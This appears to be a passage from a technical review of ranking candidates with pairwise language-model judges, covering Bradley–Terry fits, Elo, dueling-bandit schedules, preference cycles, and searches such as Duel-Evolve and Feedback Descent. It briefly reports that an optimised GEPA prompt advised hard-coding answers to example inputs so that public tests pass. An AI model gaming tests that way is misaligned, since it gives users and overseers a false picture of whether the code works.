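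calls per usable verdict = 2 / (1 − f)

This comes to 2.9 calls at the average rate in *LLMAdBench*. The discarded verdicts are also mostly on close pairs, so a search loses information about the candidates that are hardest to separate. This loss matters more as the search goes on and the surviving candidates become more alike.

Haiku 5.5's results in *To Jev or Not to Jev* show how much the extra calls improve accuracy. By a rough estimate, it judged about 55% of pairs correctly in both orders and about 15% incorrectly in both. Keeping only the consistent verdicts would raise its accuracy from 70% to 78%, but more than a fifth of those verdicts would still be wrong.

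Wu and colleagues used fewer calls by putting the two candidates in random order and judging each pair once. Position bias then adds noise to the results but doesn't favour any candidate on average. This is reasonable when each candidate faces many opponents, because the noise averages out and the saved calls can be used for more comparisons. It's riskier when a single verdict determines which candidate survives, as in the unicorn search, which is why Lee and colleagues judged every pair twice.

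Neither method removes errors that depend on what the candidates contain. Tripathi and colleagues combined verdicts from both orders, but confident or flattering wording still reversed a third of the comparisons. A judge that believes a false claim will prefer the answer that repeats it, whichever position that answer is in. A judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, the judges that changed their verdicts least across all pairs did not reliably produce the rankings closest to the teachers'.

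## How do many noisy comparisons become one ranking?

A judge's verdict covers only two candidates, and a second call on the same pair may reverse it. To rank a whole pool, a search has to combine many verdicts and choose which pairs to compare, since there are rarely enough calls to compare them all. Counting wins is the simplest approach, but it misleads when candidates face different opponents. A candidate that wins three of four comparisons against weak opponents may be worse than one that wins two of four against the strongest.

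### From wins and losses to utilities

The Bradley–Terry model allows for the strength of the opposition by estimating every candidate's utility together. It assumes that the chance of i beating j depends only on the gap between their utilities:

P(i beats j) = sigmoid(uᵢ − uⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uᵢ − uⱼ))

Two outputs with equal utilities each have a 50% chance of being preferred. As the gap in utility grows, the higher-utility output's chance approaches 100%. The gap equals the logarithm of the odds that the higher-utility output is preferred.

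Suppose A beats B in three comparisons out of four. The odds are 3 to 1, which implies a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. If B has the same record against C, the gaps add up, and A's score is 2.20 above C's. That gives odds of 9 to 1, so the model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, even though the two have never been compared. Such predictions let a search rank a large pool from a small share of the possible pairs. They depend on the assumption that one number can describe each candidate, and they reflect the judge's preferences, which may differ from true quality.

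### Estimates with a margin of error

With the formula alone, the verdicts can't determine the utilities' overall level, because adding the same amount to every utility changes no prediction. The best fit also gives an infinite utility to any candidate that has never lost, even if it has won only once.

Karlekar and colleagues solve both problems with a *prior*, an assumption about the utilities before any comparisons. Theirs is Gaussian, a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ₀. They then find the most probable utilities given the prior and the verdicts, which means maximising:

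Σ log P(winner beats loser) − Σ uᵢ² / (2σ₀²)

The first sum is higher when the utilities make the recorded verdicts likely, and the second penalises utilities far from zero. With σ₀ = 1, one win gives a utility gap of only 0.67, or a 66% chance of winning again. Ten wins in a row give a gap of 2.13, or an 89% chance. In the example above, the prior reduces the gap between A and C from 2.20 to 1.01, and the predicted chance of A beating C from 90% to 73%. With more comparisons, the prior would matter less.

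The search also needs to know how uncertain each estimate is. The exact distribution of plausible utilities has no simple formula, so Karlekar and colleagues use a *Laplace approximation*, which replaces it with a bell curve that has the same peak and the same curvature there. A sharp peak means that the verdicts rule out nearby values. They keep only each candidate's own curvature, which gives:

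varianceᵢ = 1 / (1/σ₀² + Σ p(1 − p))

The sum covers candidate i's comparisons, and p is the fitted chance of winning each one. An even match adds 0.25 to the sum, but a match with a 90% favourite adds only 0.09, so close matches reduce uncertainty fastest. In the example, B's standard deviation is 0.59 after eight comparisons, and A's is 0.72 after four. This shortcut ignores that errors in A's and B's estimates tend to be correlated. A full calculation gives 0.80 for A, so the search uses standard deviations that are somewhat too low.

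Karlekar and colleagues also drop any verdict that changes when the candidates are shown in a different order. Dropping these verdicts can distort the fit. For example, if one candidate clearly beats another three times and clearly loses once, the fit treats the pair the same whether there were also ten dropped verdicts or none, although ten would suggest that the candidates are closely matched.

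### The budget problem

A pool of N candidates contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Duel-Evolve, Karlekar and colleagues' method, keeps up to 200 candidates. A full pool therefore has 19,900 pairs, and judging each pair once in both orders would take 39,800 calls. Most of those calls would compare candidates that are clearly not the best.

Researchers who work on dueling bandits study how to make better use of comparisons. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The usual aim is low *regret*, the total quality lost by trying options worse than the best one. Researchers devised the dueling version for search engines, where regret mattered because every comparison showed results to a real user. In a language-model search, comparing two poor candidates harms nobody, so only the final choice and the number of calls matter.

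*Thompson sampling*, a common strategy for bandit problems, draws a random value for each option from the range that the evidence allows, then picks the option with the highest draw. It therefore tries each option in proportion to how likely that option is to be the best. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) extends the idea to comparisons by making two independent rounds of draws, one for each side of the pair.

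### Double Thompson Sampling with utilities

Duel-Evolve uses a version based on the Bradley–Terry model. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit a utility and a standard deviation for every candidate, using all the verdicts so far.
2. Set aside any candidate whose upper confidence limit is below the best lower limit in the pool.
3. Draw a random utility for each remaining candidate from its bell curve.
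4. Pair the candidates with the highest draws, ask the judge to compare them, and add the verdicts to the record.

With the estimates above, the utility drawn for C would be higher than the one drawn for A about one time in six. C therefore still gets some comparisons, but fewer as the evidence against it grows. The verdicts on a discarded candidate stay in the record because they are also evidence about the opponents it faced.

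### Double Thompson Sampling with separate pairs

Wu and colleagues use a version closer to the original in the Prompt Duel Optimizer, their method for finding good prompts. It estimates a separate chance of winning for every pair and assigns no utilities. If prompt i has beaten prompt j Wᵢⱼ times and lost Wⱼᵢ times, the plausible values for its chance of winning follow a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability:

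P(i beats j) ~ Beta(Wᵢⱼ + 1, Wⱼᵢ + 1)

A record of 3 wins and 1 loss gives a Beta(4, 2) distribution, which has a mean of 0.67. About 19% of draws from it fall below 0.5. For two prompts that have never been compared, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

To rank the prompts, the method uses the *Copeland score*, the number of opponents that a candidate beats more than half the time. Each round goes as follows:

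1. Give every prompt an optimistic Copeland score by counting the opponents it could still turn out to beat, given the upper confidence limit on its win rate. Keep the prompts with the highest score.
2. Draw a random chance of winning for each pair. Among the prompts kept, choose the one that beats the most opponents in this draw as the leader.
3. Leave out opponents that the leader has already clearly beaten. Make new draws for the others, and choose the opponent with the highest drawn chance of beating the leader.
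4. Compare the two prompts' outputs and add the wins to the record.

Estimating each pair's win probability separately avoids assuming that one utility explains all of a prompt's results. However, the method can't use prompt A's and prompt C's results against prompt B to estimate how often A beats C. For 50 prompts, it has to estimate 1,225 win probabilities, whereas Bradley–Terry needs 50 utilities.

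Wu and Liu give an extreme example to explain the optimistic scores. One candidate beats each of the others 50.1% of the time. A rival loses to it by that margin but always beats the rest. Random draws alone would usually make the rival the leader. With the optimistic scores, enough comparisons between the two eventually show that the rival can't beat every opponent, and the algorithm drops it. But confirming such a small margin would take about a million comparisons, and for most purposes the rival is the better choice. Wu and Liu note that average win rate, the *Borda* criterion, may suit such a case better.

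They also proved that regret grows no faster than K² log T, where K is the number of candidates and T the number of comparisons. The proof assumes a fixed set of candidates, win probabilities that never change, and a judge unaffected by the order in which a pair is shown. Language-model judges are affected by this order, and both search methods keep adding candidates, so the guarantee does not apply to these methods.

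### Knockouts, Swiss rounds and Elo ratings

Simpler methods use tournament schedules from sport. In a knockout, the loser of each comparison drops out, so finding a winner among 16 candidates takes 15 comparisons. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which trained judges to reason before giving a verdict, used knockouts to choose among eight answers to each mathematics problem, and accuracy rose with each round.

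In a knockout, one wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate, a risk with a known mathematical bound when answers are only right or wrong. Two strong candidates may also meet early, which eliminates one of them too soon. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduced this second problem in *ArenaRL* by seeding the bracket. They produced one reference output by always taking the model's most likely next token, compared every other candidate with it, and used the results to keep the strongest candidates apart. This takes about 2N comparisons for N candidates, and they report a ranking nearly as accurate as that of a *round-robin*, in which every pair meets. But they measured accuracy against the round-robin ranking, so the judge's consistent mistakes would not count as errors.

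A Swiss tournament eliminates no candidates. Each round pairs candidates with similar records, so later comparisons are mostly close matches. Singh and colleagues use this schedule in V1-Infer. They start with random pairs and continue until every solution has had a minimum number of comparisons. They then sort the solutions by weighted win rate and compare neighbouring solutions that have not yet been paired.

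*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) introduces a related schedule for adding a new model to an existing ranking. As in a binary search, each result moves the new model up or down, and the next opponent comes from near its new position. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes five opponents instead of 19. A search that keeps producing candidates also has to add each one to an existing ranking.

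Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve as Bradley–Terry on a different scale, so that a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Instead of fitting all the results together, the system adjusts two ratings after each match. Liu and colleagues start every prompt or program at 1600. If a new version rated 1600 meets its parent, now at 1700, its expected score is:

1 / (1 + 10^((1700 − 1600)/400)) = 0.36

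A win counts as 1, and the update multiplies the surprise by a step size of 32:

1600 + 32 × (1 − 0.36) = 1620.5

The parent's rating drops to 1679.5. If the new version had lost, its rating would have dropped by only 11.5 points, because a loss was the expected result. In Liu and colleagues' Soft Elo, each new version plays its parent and three random members of the pool on three examples each, which makes 12 updates. Soft Elo also multiplies each update by a confidence weight, the average probability that the agent gave to the tokens of its previous response. This weight measures the agent's confidence in its own answer, not the judge's confidence in the verdict.

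Elo is quick to compute, but the order of the matches affects the result. Suppose two candidates start at 1600 and each beats the other once. The winner of the earlier match ends at 1598.5 and the winner of the later one at 1601.5. Bradley–Terry would rate them equal. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) tested this effect by shuffling the same matches many times and averaging the ratings. A search that stores its verdicts could also shuffle and average them, or simply fit Bradley–Terry to them.

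### How much the schedule matters

Singh and colleagues compared V1-Infer's Swiss pairing with random pairing on 131 programming problems. For each problem, GPT-OSS-20B wrote 16 solutions and made 48 of the 120 possible comparisons. The chosen solution was correct for 76.3% of the problems with Swiss pairing and 72.5% with random pairing, a difference of five problems.

Wu and colleagues compared six ways of choosing pairs from a pool of 50 prompts for answering search-engine questions. The table shows the average score, on a scale from 1 to 5, of the leading prompt after 15 rounds of 50 comparisons each.

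| Type of question | Double Thompson Sampling | Self-Sparring | RMED | RUCB | MergeRUCB | Random pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description | 4.61 | 4.59 | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.53 | 4.48 |
| Entity | 4.48 | 4.50 | 4.45 | 4.40 | 4.42 | 4.44 |
| Numeric | 4.11 | 4.11 | 4.05 | 4.03 | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Location | 4.45 | 4.43 | 4.42 | 4.39 | 4.41 | 4.33 |

Self-Sparring also relies on random draws, while the next three strategies choose pairs by fixed rules based on how uncertain each result is. Double Thompson Sampling beat random pairing by only 0.04 to 0.13 points, but it needed fewer rounds. On three of the four tasks, its leader after five rounds scored no more than 0.01 below random pairing's leader after fifteen. Random pairing beat two of the fixed-rule strategies on Entity questions.

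Wu and colleagues suspect that the fixed rules use too many comparisons to separate prompts that are almost equally good. Singh and colleagues instead seek out close matches because those are the most informative. Both views can be right if mistakes matter more in one setting than in the other. Choosing the slightly worse of two similar prompts does little harm, but when two solutions have similar ratings, one may work and the other fail.

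Results on Swiss schedules suggest that a search can skip most pairs. In *WATERFALL*, a round-robin cost $15.40 and a Swiss tournament $8.48, and both produced the same top three at the later of two checkpoints. The cheapest method, at $2.97, was king of the hill, in which a champion faces one challenger at a time, as in the unicorn search. At the earlier checkpoint, it picked a different winner from the other two methods. *HumorRank* (2026), which ranks nine models by their jokes, measured how well rankings from different judges agreed using Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. Comparing all 36 pairs for each prompt gave a tau of 0.889, 12 pairs gave 0.861 and 8 pairs gave 0.806. These figures measure how stable the rankings are across judges, but stable rankings could still be wrong if the judges share the same poor judgement of what is funny.

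In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated 100 items with known values, so they could measure accuracy directly. With about 550 comparisons, only full Swiss tournaments reliably beat random pairs combined with Bradley–Terry. The best Swiss version favoured pairs with uncertain results, and repeated round-robins needed more than 15,000 comparisons to clearly overtake it. The simulated judge made random errors but no repeated ones, which made ranking easier than it would be with a real language model.

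Wu and colleagues ran Double Thompson Sampling on 20 prompts with an oracle judge that always chose the more accurate prompt, and the algorithm found the best one by round 4. When Llama 3.3 70B was the judge, the algorithm's leading prompt on Tracking-7, the object-swapping task, rose to second place by accuracy. On Geometric, where Llama judged only slightly better than chance, the leading prompt stayed between about sixth and eighth place however many rounds they ran.

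### When verdicts form a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by three wins to one. No ranking is consistent with all three results. Each candidate has four wins and four losses, so Bradley–Terry gives all three the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair, instead of the observed 75%. The utilities and their uncertainty would be the same if every pair had finished 2 to 2. A search that uses only the fit therefore can't distinguish a judge that sees no difference between the candidates from one with cyclic preferences.

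Some cycles are noise. About 3% of the time, three equally good candidates would produce a cycle, in either direction, in which each pair splits 3 to 1. With one verdict per pair, a judge choosing at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples.

Xu and colleagues measured cycles by having judges compare the outputs of three models on the same instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of instructions, with the highest rate when the three models were similar in strength. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% whichever models it compared, close to what coin-flipping would produce. Position bias caused only some of the inconsistency. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

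A low average rate of cycles can hide individual documents on which a judge is very inconsistent. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When they judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed cycles, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. For one document, Mistral Small produced cycles in 17 of the 56 triples, more than random choices would produce on average.

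Gupta and Kumar also ranked the summaries by win rate, by Bradley–Terry and by three methods designed to handle cycles, then compared the results with human rankings. Changing the ranking method moved Kendall's tau by at most 0.07, which corresponds to one pair in a different order. Changing the judge moved it from 0.07 to as much as 0.71. For a search with a limited budget, a better judge is therefore likely to help more than a better way of resolving cycles.

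Some cycles don't come from random errors. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models to compare jokes, city populations, isotopes and people in moral dilemmas. If a single ranking with random noise explained the choices, a model that usually prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C at least as often as it prefers A to B or B to C. In almost every combination of model and task, the choices broke this rule by more than noise could explain, even with the prompt wording and the order of the options held fixed. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS-20B chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to hit the old woman over the athlete.

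Their explanation is that a model's choices can come from a mixture of several consistent rankings. Suppose a model ranks three candidates A, B, C on one occasion, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third. In total, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Such a mixture often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did, though for Gemma 4 31B a single ranking was enough on three of the four tasks. If a judge switches between criteria, more comparisons won't reveal one true order, and stating the criterion in the judge's prompt may help more.

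*TrustJudge* (2025) also counts a judge as inconsistent if it rates A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefers A to C. That standard seems too strict, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

Cycles are rarer when a method averages over many inputs. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among models after averaging GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions and both presentation orders. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that several real datasets have a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other more than half the time. A search for a good prompt, which averages over many inputs, should therefore meet fewer cycles than a search for the answer to one question.

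When no Condorcet winner exists, an algorithm that looks for one can fail to identify the Copeland winner, the candidate that beats the most opponents. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) describes how an algorithm from the same family as RMED may instead spend its comparisons proving that various candidates each lose to someone. A Copeland winner always exists (*Copeland Dueling Bandits*, 2015), but there may be several. In the three-way cycle, each candidate beats one opponent, so all three tie. Wu and Liu's basic algorithm breaks such ties at random.

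Copeland scores also change when the pool contains duplicates. If a search adds an exact copy of C to the cycle, B beats two opponents while the others each beat one, so B wins without having improved. Language models often repeat themselves. For some programming problems, Karlekar and colleagues found that half of a new batch duplicated earlier programs, and they discarded the copies. Removing duplicates matters even more for a method that ranks by Copeland score.

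*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) studies the *von Neumann winner*, a rule that copies don't affect. It is a lottery over candidates that wins at least half the time, on average, against any single opponent. For the three-way cycle, the lottery gives each candidate a one-third chance. Against A, the candidates A, B and C win 50%, 25% and 75% of the time, so the lottery wins 50% on average. If a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery always picks it. A search must eventually return one output, so a lottery is probably more useful for deciding which candidates to revise next. It can keep all three members of a cycle as options, while a forced ranking might discard some of them.

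## Can comparisons alone improve the answer to a single problem?

Ranking can only pick the best of the existing candidates, so a search has to use the comparisons to generate better ones. Feedback Descent keeps one current best candidate and gives the generator the judge's comments on earlier attempts. Duel-Evolve keeps a large pool of candidates and has the generator build on several of them at once. Both methods improved answers in tests, but it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the comparisons.

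### One current best candidate and written reasons

Feedback Descent, the method behind the unicorn drawings, relies heavily on the comments that come with each verdict. Lee and colleagues point out that a bare verdict carries at most one bit of information. It shows which drawing won but not what to change, whereas a comment such as "needs more defined horn shape" points to a particular edit. They compare comments to gradients, which give the direction in which a function rises fastest. In an idealised model, a search with such directions converges at the same rate however many dimensions the problem has, while a search with only scores or verdicts slows exponentially as dimensions are added. Real comments can be vague or contradictory, so Lee and colleagues offer this result as motivation, not as a guarantee.

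The drawing experiments covered four subjects (a unicorn, a robot, a mushroom and a city skyline) in five styles, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini as generators and GPT-5-mini as judge. After five rounds, the search's drawings were compared with drawings from direct prompting, in which the generator makes a single best attempt. In runs that started from drawings made without the judge's rubric, the search won every comparison in 19 of the 20 combinations of subject and style, and 83% of comparisons in the other. In a harder set of runs, it started from the strongest drawings the generator could make with the rubric in its prompt. It won every comparison in 13 of the 20 combinations, and its lowest win rate was 50%, for the ink-wash skyline.

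The judge preferred drawings produced by repeated revision to those produced by direct prompting, even when both had the same instructions. But every verdict in the search came with a comment, so these results can't show whether verdicts alone would have been enough.

The molecule experiments did separate the two, although no language model acted as judge. The software's score combined its estimates of binding strength (the Vina value, where lower is better) and resemblance to a drug (the QED value, from 0 to 1):

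score = −Vina − 10 × (1 − QED)

A molecule with a Vina value of −11 and a QED of 0.9 therefore scores 10. The comments included chemical properties, similar known compounds and the full binding results. Lee and colleagues ran the search for six proteins, then ran it again with parts of the feedback missing or scrambled.

| Feedback to the generator | Average score over six proteins |
| --- | --- |
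| Verdicts and comments | 9.91 |
| Verdicts only | 8.17 |
| None, with independent samples | 8.13 |
| Comments shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

When the generator received only a verdict on whether its newest molecule was better than the previous one, the search did better than independent sampling on three proteins and worse on the other three. The verdicts hardly helped, even though they were more reliable than a language model's because they followed directly from the score the search was meant to raise. Almost all of the gain came from the comments, and it was large enough for the search to beat the best of 260,155 known molecules on three of the six proteins.

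Another check suggests that the generator used the comments. Lee and colleagues showed a language model each new molecule with the true feedback and a scrambled version, and asked which one the molecule followed more closely. The model chose the true feedback in 81% of 400 comparisons. They also shuffled some of the comments to see how much noise the search could tolerate. On two of three proteins, shuffling a quarter of the comments hurt results more than shuffling half, so results probably vary a lot between runs. The difference of 0.04 between giving only verdicts and giving no feedback is too small to mean anything.

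The size of the comments' effect may be specific to chemistry, because the molecule comments contained facts from databases and simulations that the generator didn't have. A language model's comments on a drawing or an argument can include only what the model detects in it, and if the same model generated the work, the comments may add little new information.

Feedback Descent also did well at improving prompts, but it had labelled examples to guide it. With Qwen3-8B, its average accuracy on four benchmarks was 62.4%, against 61.3% for GEPA, the prompt-rewriting method that relies on scores. With GPT-4.1 mini, Feedback Descent averaged 66.6% and GEPA 67.0%.

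### How Duel-Evolve builds on a pool

Duel-Evolve makes up for the small amount of information in each verdict by collecting many of them. Karlekar and colleagues run a separate search for every problem, with one model as both generator and judge. The search works as follows:

1. The generator writes a first batch of candidates from the problem alone.
2. Double Thompson Sampling chooses pairs to compare, and the judge sees each pair in both orders.
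3. The program fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the verdicts so far, which gives every candidate an estimated utility and a margin of error.
4. It removes candidates that are very unlikely to be the best and keeps the pool to at most 200.
5. For each new candidate, it picks several parents from the pool. The choice depends partly on random draws from the estimated utilities and partly on how recent the candidates are.
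6. The generator reads the parents and writes a new candidate. The new batch joins the pool, and the process repeats from step 2.

Including recent candidates probably gives new ideas a chance before they have won many comparisons. The random draws have a similar effect.

For mathematics questions, each batch has 12 candidates and each new candidate has six parents. The generator receives each parent's answer, reasoning and estimated utility as a number. Its prompt includes a warning that the parents may contain mistakes, and instructions to point out flaws, recheck all the options, and never copy an answer without verifying it. Because the generator doesn't receive the judge's one-sentence explanation of each verdict, the mathematics experiment is the closest of these tests to improvement by comparisons alone.

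The required format also has the judge pick a winner before it writes any reasoning. Judges usually do better when they reason first, so putting the explanation before the choice might have made the verdicts more reliable.

The version for programming problems uses batches of 40 and five parents per candidate, and it gives the generator much more information. The prompt shows each parent's code and reasoning, the judge's explanations of a recent win and a recent loss, and the results of running the code on public tests. It also includes a notepad of up to 500 characters, where the generator records observations for later attempts, such as unusual inputs that caused errors. The template does not list the estimated utilities, so they affect the generator only through the choice of parents. The programming experiment therefore tests a combination of comparisons, written feedback and test results.

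### Results on mathematics and programming

Karlekar and colleagues tested the mathematics version on 150 four-option questions from MathBench, 50 each at middle-school, high-school and college level. They left out questions that only test knowledge of definitions and formulas. The generator and judge were both Gemma-3-4b-it, an open model with about four billion parameters. The table shows the results of the two searches alongside their reported baselines for single attempts and majority voting.

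| Method | Accuracy on MathBench |
| --- | --- |
| One attempt with step-by-step reasoning | 57.3% |
| Majority vote over several attempts | 62.7% |
| Feedback Descent | about 72% |
| Duel-Evolve | 94.0% |

Accuracy rose from 57% to 90% in the first ten generations and reached 94% by generation 64. At the end, the search had the right answer to 98% of the middle-school questions and 92% of the questions at each higher level. Its 22-point lead over Feedback Descent amounts to 33 questions, too many to attribute to chance.

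The programming test used 99 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, split evenly among easy, medium and hard. The model was Gemma-3-27b-it, compressed to use less memory. A program counted as correct only if it passed every hidden test. After 200 generations, Duel-Evolve had solved 37 of the 99 problems (37.4%).

That result was about 12 percentage points better than Feedback Descent and GEPA, although the abstract in Karlekar and colleagues' conference listing puts the lead at over 11. Duel-Evolve's lead over the strongest baseline must be smaller, because Best-of-N, which compares independent attempts and picks one without revising any, also did better than Feedback Descent and GEPA. The sample is also small, and 37 successes in 99 problems give a margin of error of about nine points either way. Comparisons between the methods are somewhat more precise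 because they all faced the same problems.

### What produced the improvement?

The comparison with Best-of-N is the only one that tests part of Duel-Evolve separately. Best-of-N uses the same judge and the same Bradley–Terry model, but it produces all its candidates in one generation, without using earlier candidates as parents. The difference in results between the two methods therefore measures what parents and later generations add.

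On MathBench, ranking independent attempts by comparison (Best-of-N) did about as well as choosing the most common answer (majority voting), so its accuracy was near 63%. Feedback Descent did better than Best-of-N, even though it keeps only one candidate and has no statistical model of the verdicts. This suggests that on these questions, letting the generator read earlier attempts mattered more than ranking the attempts accurately.

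Best-of-N was the strongest baseline on LiveCodeBench. Karlekar and colleagues attribute this to a higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's outputs more varied and so gives the judge more to choose from. They had raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 because the generator kept producing duplicate programs. The judge also saw the public test results, which may have made good programs easier to recognise.

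The loop uses comparisons to choose strong parents, and it also has the model read several attempts before trying again. Reading several attempts can help even without comparisons, because the model may notice where they disagree or adopt the most common answer. Karlekar and colleagues didn't run the control that would measure the value of the comparisons, which is the same loop with parents chosen at random and no utilities in the prompt. They also didn't test random pairing in place of Thompson sampling, or try removing the notepad and the judge's explanations from the programming prompts. The jump from about 63% to 94% shows that the whole loop works on these questions, but the comparisons may account for only part of the gain.

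The amount of computation also differed. Duel-Evolve writes 1,800 candidates for each mathematics question (150 generations of 12) and 8,000 programs for each programming problem (200 generations of 40, before it discards duplicates). The judge's calls add to this computation, and each prompt is long because it contains several complete parents. Feedback Descent writes one candidate per round, so it produces one-twelfth or one-fortieth as many candidates in the same number of rounds.

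Some of Duel-Evolve's lead on MathBench would probably remain in a fairer comparison. Duel-Evolve reached 90% after ten generations, or about 120 candidates, while Feedback Descent finished at about 72% after 150 rounds. Duel-Evolve uses more compute per candidate, though, because it makes more comparisons and uses longer prompts. Karlekar and colleagues acknowledge that the iterative methods use more compute than simple sampling, but they compare the iterative methods with one another by generation. Giving every method the same number of tokens, as Oved and colleagues did for other evolutionary searches, would be fairer.

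The version of Feedback Descent in these tests was also weaker than the original in some ways. Lee and colleagues had not released their code, so Karlekar and colleagues wrote their own version. Their version judged each pair once, in random order, whereas the original drawing experiments required the same winner in both orders. A single wrong judgment could therefore replace a correct answer with an incorrect one. The generator also saw only the last 15 attempts, to keep its prompts short.

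GEPA looks for one prompt that works on many questions, while Duel-Evolve uses its whole budget on the answer to one question. The prompt GEPA learned from labelled MathBench questions was full of formulas for electrical circuits and even included the rules of the dice game craps. It scored 67% on the questions used to select it but did worse on the test questions. The labels gave GEPA more information than Duel-Evolve had, but most of it was of little use on the test questions.

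For LiveCodeBench, GEPA worked on the test problems themselves, with public tests as feedback. It was slow to run, so Karlekar and colleagues stopped it after 125 iterations and extended its last result across the rest of the graph. GEPA's final prompt includes advice to hard-code the answers to the example inputs before attempting a general solution. Hard-coding can pass the public tests but doesn't help with the hidden ones. Duel-Evolve's instructions forbid it. They also give limits on how slow an algorithm may be for each input size, which GEPA's starting prompt lacked. These handwritten instructions may account for part of Duel-Evolve's lead over GEPA.

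The programming result is also limited as evidence about searching without a score, because both the generator and the judge saw public test results. Passing these tests didn't guarantee success, but failing one was firm evidence that a program was wrong. Feedback Descent and GEPA had public test results too, so the comparison between methods is still informative, though it isn't a comparison of methods that use preferences alone.

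Both Gemma models are small by current standards. Leading models now solve over 90% of LiveCodeBench problems, and many reason at length before answering. That reasoning may already include some of the checking and rewriting that Duel-Evolve adds. Karlekar and colleagues suggest using a reasoning model as the generator or judge, but they didn't test one. The MathBench gains also came from questions with four possible answers, where a pool of candidates is very likely to contain the right one.

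### Comparisons inside repeated aggregation

In Recursive Self-Aggregation, a model combines its own attempts without ranking them. It reads a few solutions at a time from a starting set and is prompted to write an improved solution based on them. The new solutions replace the old ones, and the process repeats. This is close to the control missing from Duel-Evolve, because the model still reads and rewrites solutions but gives no explicit verdicts on them.

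Singh and colleagues ran this method with 16 solutions in groups of four for ten steps. At each step they measured *Pass@N*, the probability that at least one of the N solutions is correct. On LiveCodeBench, Pass@N fell steadily for both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Aggregation can still raise the accuracy of a typical solution, but partly by making the solutions more alike, and some correct ones disappear.

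Suppose, for example, that one of 16 solutions is correct and the other 15 contain the same mistake. A random group of four has a 25% chance of including the correct solution, so on average three-quarters of the new solutions come from groups with no correct member. Each remaining group contains the correct solution and three wrong ones. Unless the model recognises the correct solution on its merits, the next set may not contain it.

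Selection by comparison avoids this loss because it leaves the original solutions unchanged. On a set of 131 LiveCodeBench problems, V1-Infer, the pairwise selection method from the same researchers, was more accurate than Recursive Self-Aggregation and needed fewer calls to the model. With 16 solutions, V1-Infer makes at most 64 calls (16 to write the solutions and 48 to compare them), while ten steps of aggregation take about 160. Selection can't return a correct solution if none of the original attempts is correct, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. But Singh and colleagues found that the accuracy of aggregated solutions rarely exceeded that share either.

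Singh and colleagues argue that the two approaches could also work together, with comparisons used at each step of aggregation to pick out promising solutions for the model to combine. This would probably be most useful for tasks such as programming, where correct solutions can look completely different, so a program can't simply count matching answers.

Duel-Evolve is a similar combination. Its generator reads several earlier solutions and writes a new one, and comparisons influence which solutions it reads. The main difference is that Duel-Evolve adds new candidates to a pool instead of replacing the old ones at every step. A correct solution can therefore stay in the pool for several generations even if the generator fails to build on it, unless the judge ranks it so low that the search removes it.

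Loss of variety seems to be a general problem for searches without an outside check. In *Squeeze Evolve*, Maheswaran, Lakhani and colleagues report that repeated evolution without a verifier speeds up the collapse towards a narrow range of solutions. They also found that using an expensive model for every step quickly becomes impractical, and their system divides the work among several models. Comparisons could slow the collapse by protecting a good but unusual candidate. They could also speed it up if the judge shares a misconception with the generator, because every round would then favour candidates that repeat it.

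In *OpenDeepThink*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) describe a similar search that maintains a population of candidates and ranks them with a Bradley–Terry model. They chose comparisons because they consider the scores a language model gives to individual candidates noisy and biased. They also assume that no reliable verifier is available.

### Tournaments of scientific hypotheses

No answer key or program can score a new hypothesis about an open scientific question, and testing one in a laboratory may take months. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, compares hypotheses to decide which are worth testing. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. Several copies of the Gemini model, each with a different role, then propose, criticise and rank hypotheses and write improved versions.

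The system ranks hypotheses in a tournament with Elo ratings. A model compares two hypotheses at a time, and for the top-ranked ones it first simulates a debate between scientists about their novelty, correctness and testability. The system then refines the top hypotheses, combines ideas from several of them, and adds the results to the tournament. It also summarises recurring criticisms from the reviews and debates and adds them to later prompts. It therefore has both a growing pool of candidates, like Duel-Evolve, and written feedback, like Feedback Descent.

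Google found that the highest ratings continued to rise as the system worked longer on a problem. This is weak evidence of better science, because the system itself judged the comparisons behind the ratings, and later hypotheses could have won by being more persuasive. As an independent check, Google ran the system on difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers, and higher-rated answers were correct more often. That is encouraging, but the result may not carry over to hypotheses that nobody has tested.

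Laboratory tests provide stronger evidence, though for far fewer hypotheses. The system proposed existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and several inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Human experts helped choose which proposals to test, so these successes reflect the experts' judgement as well as the tournament ranking. To isolate the value of the ranking, researchers would also have to test some low-rated hypotheses and see whether they fail more often.

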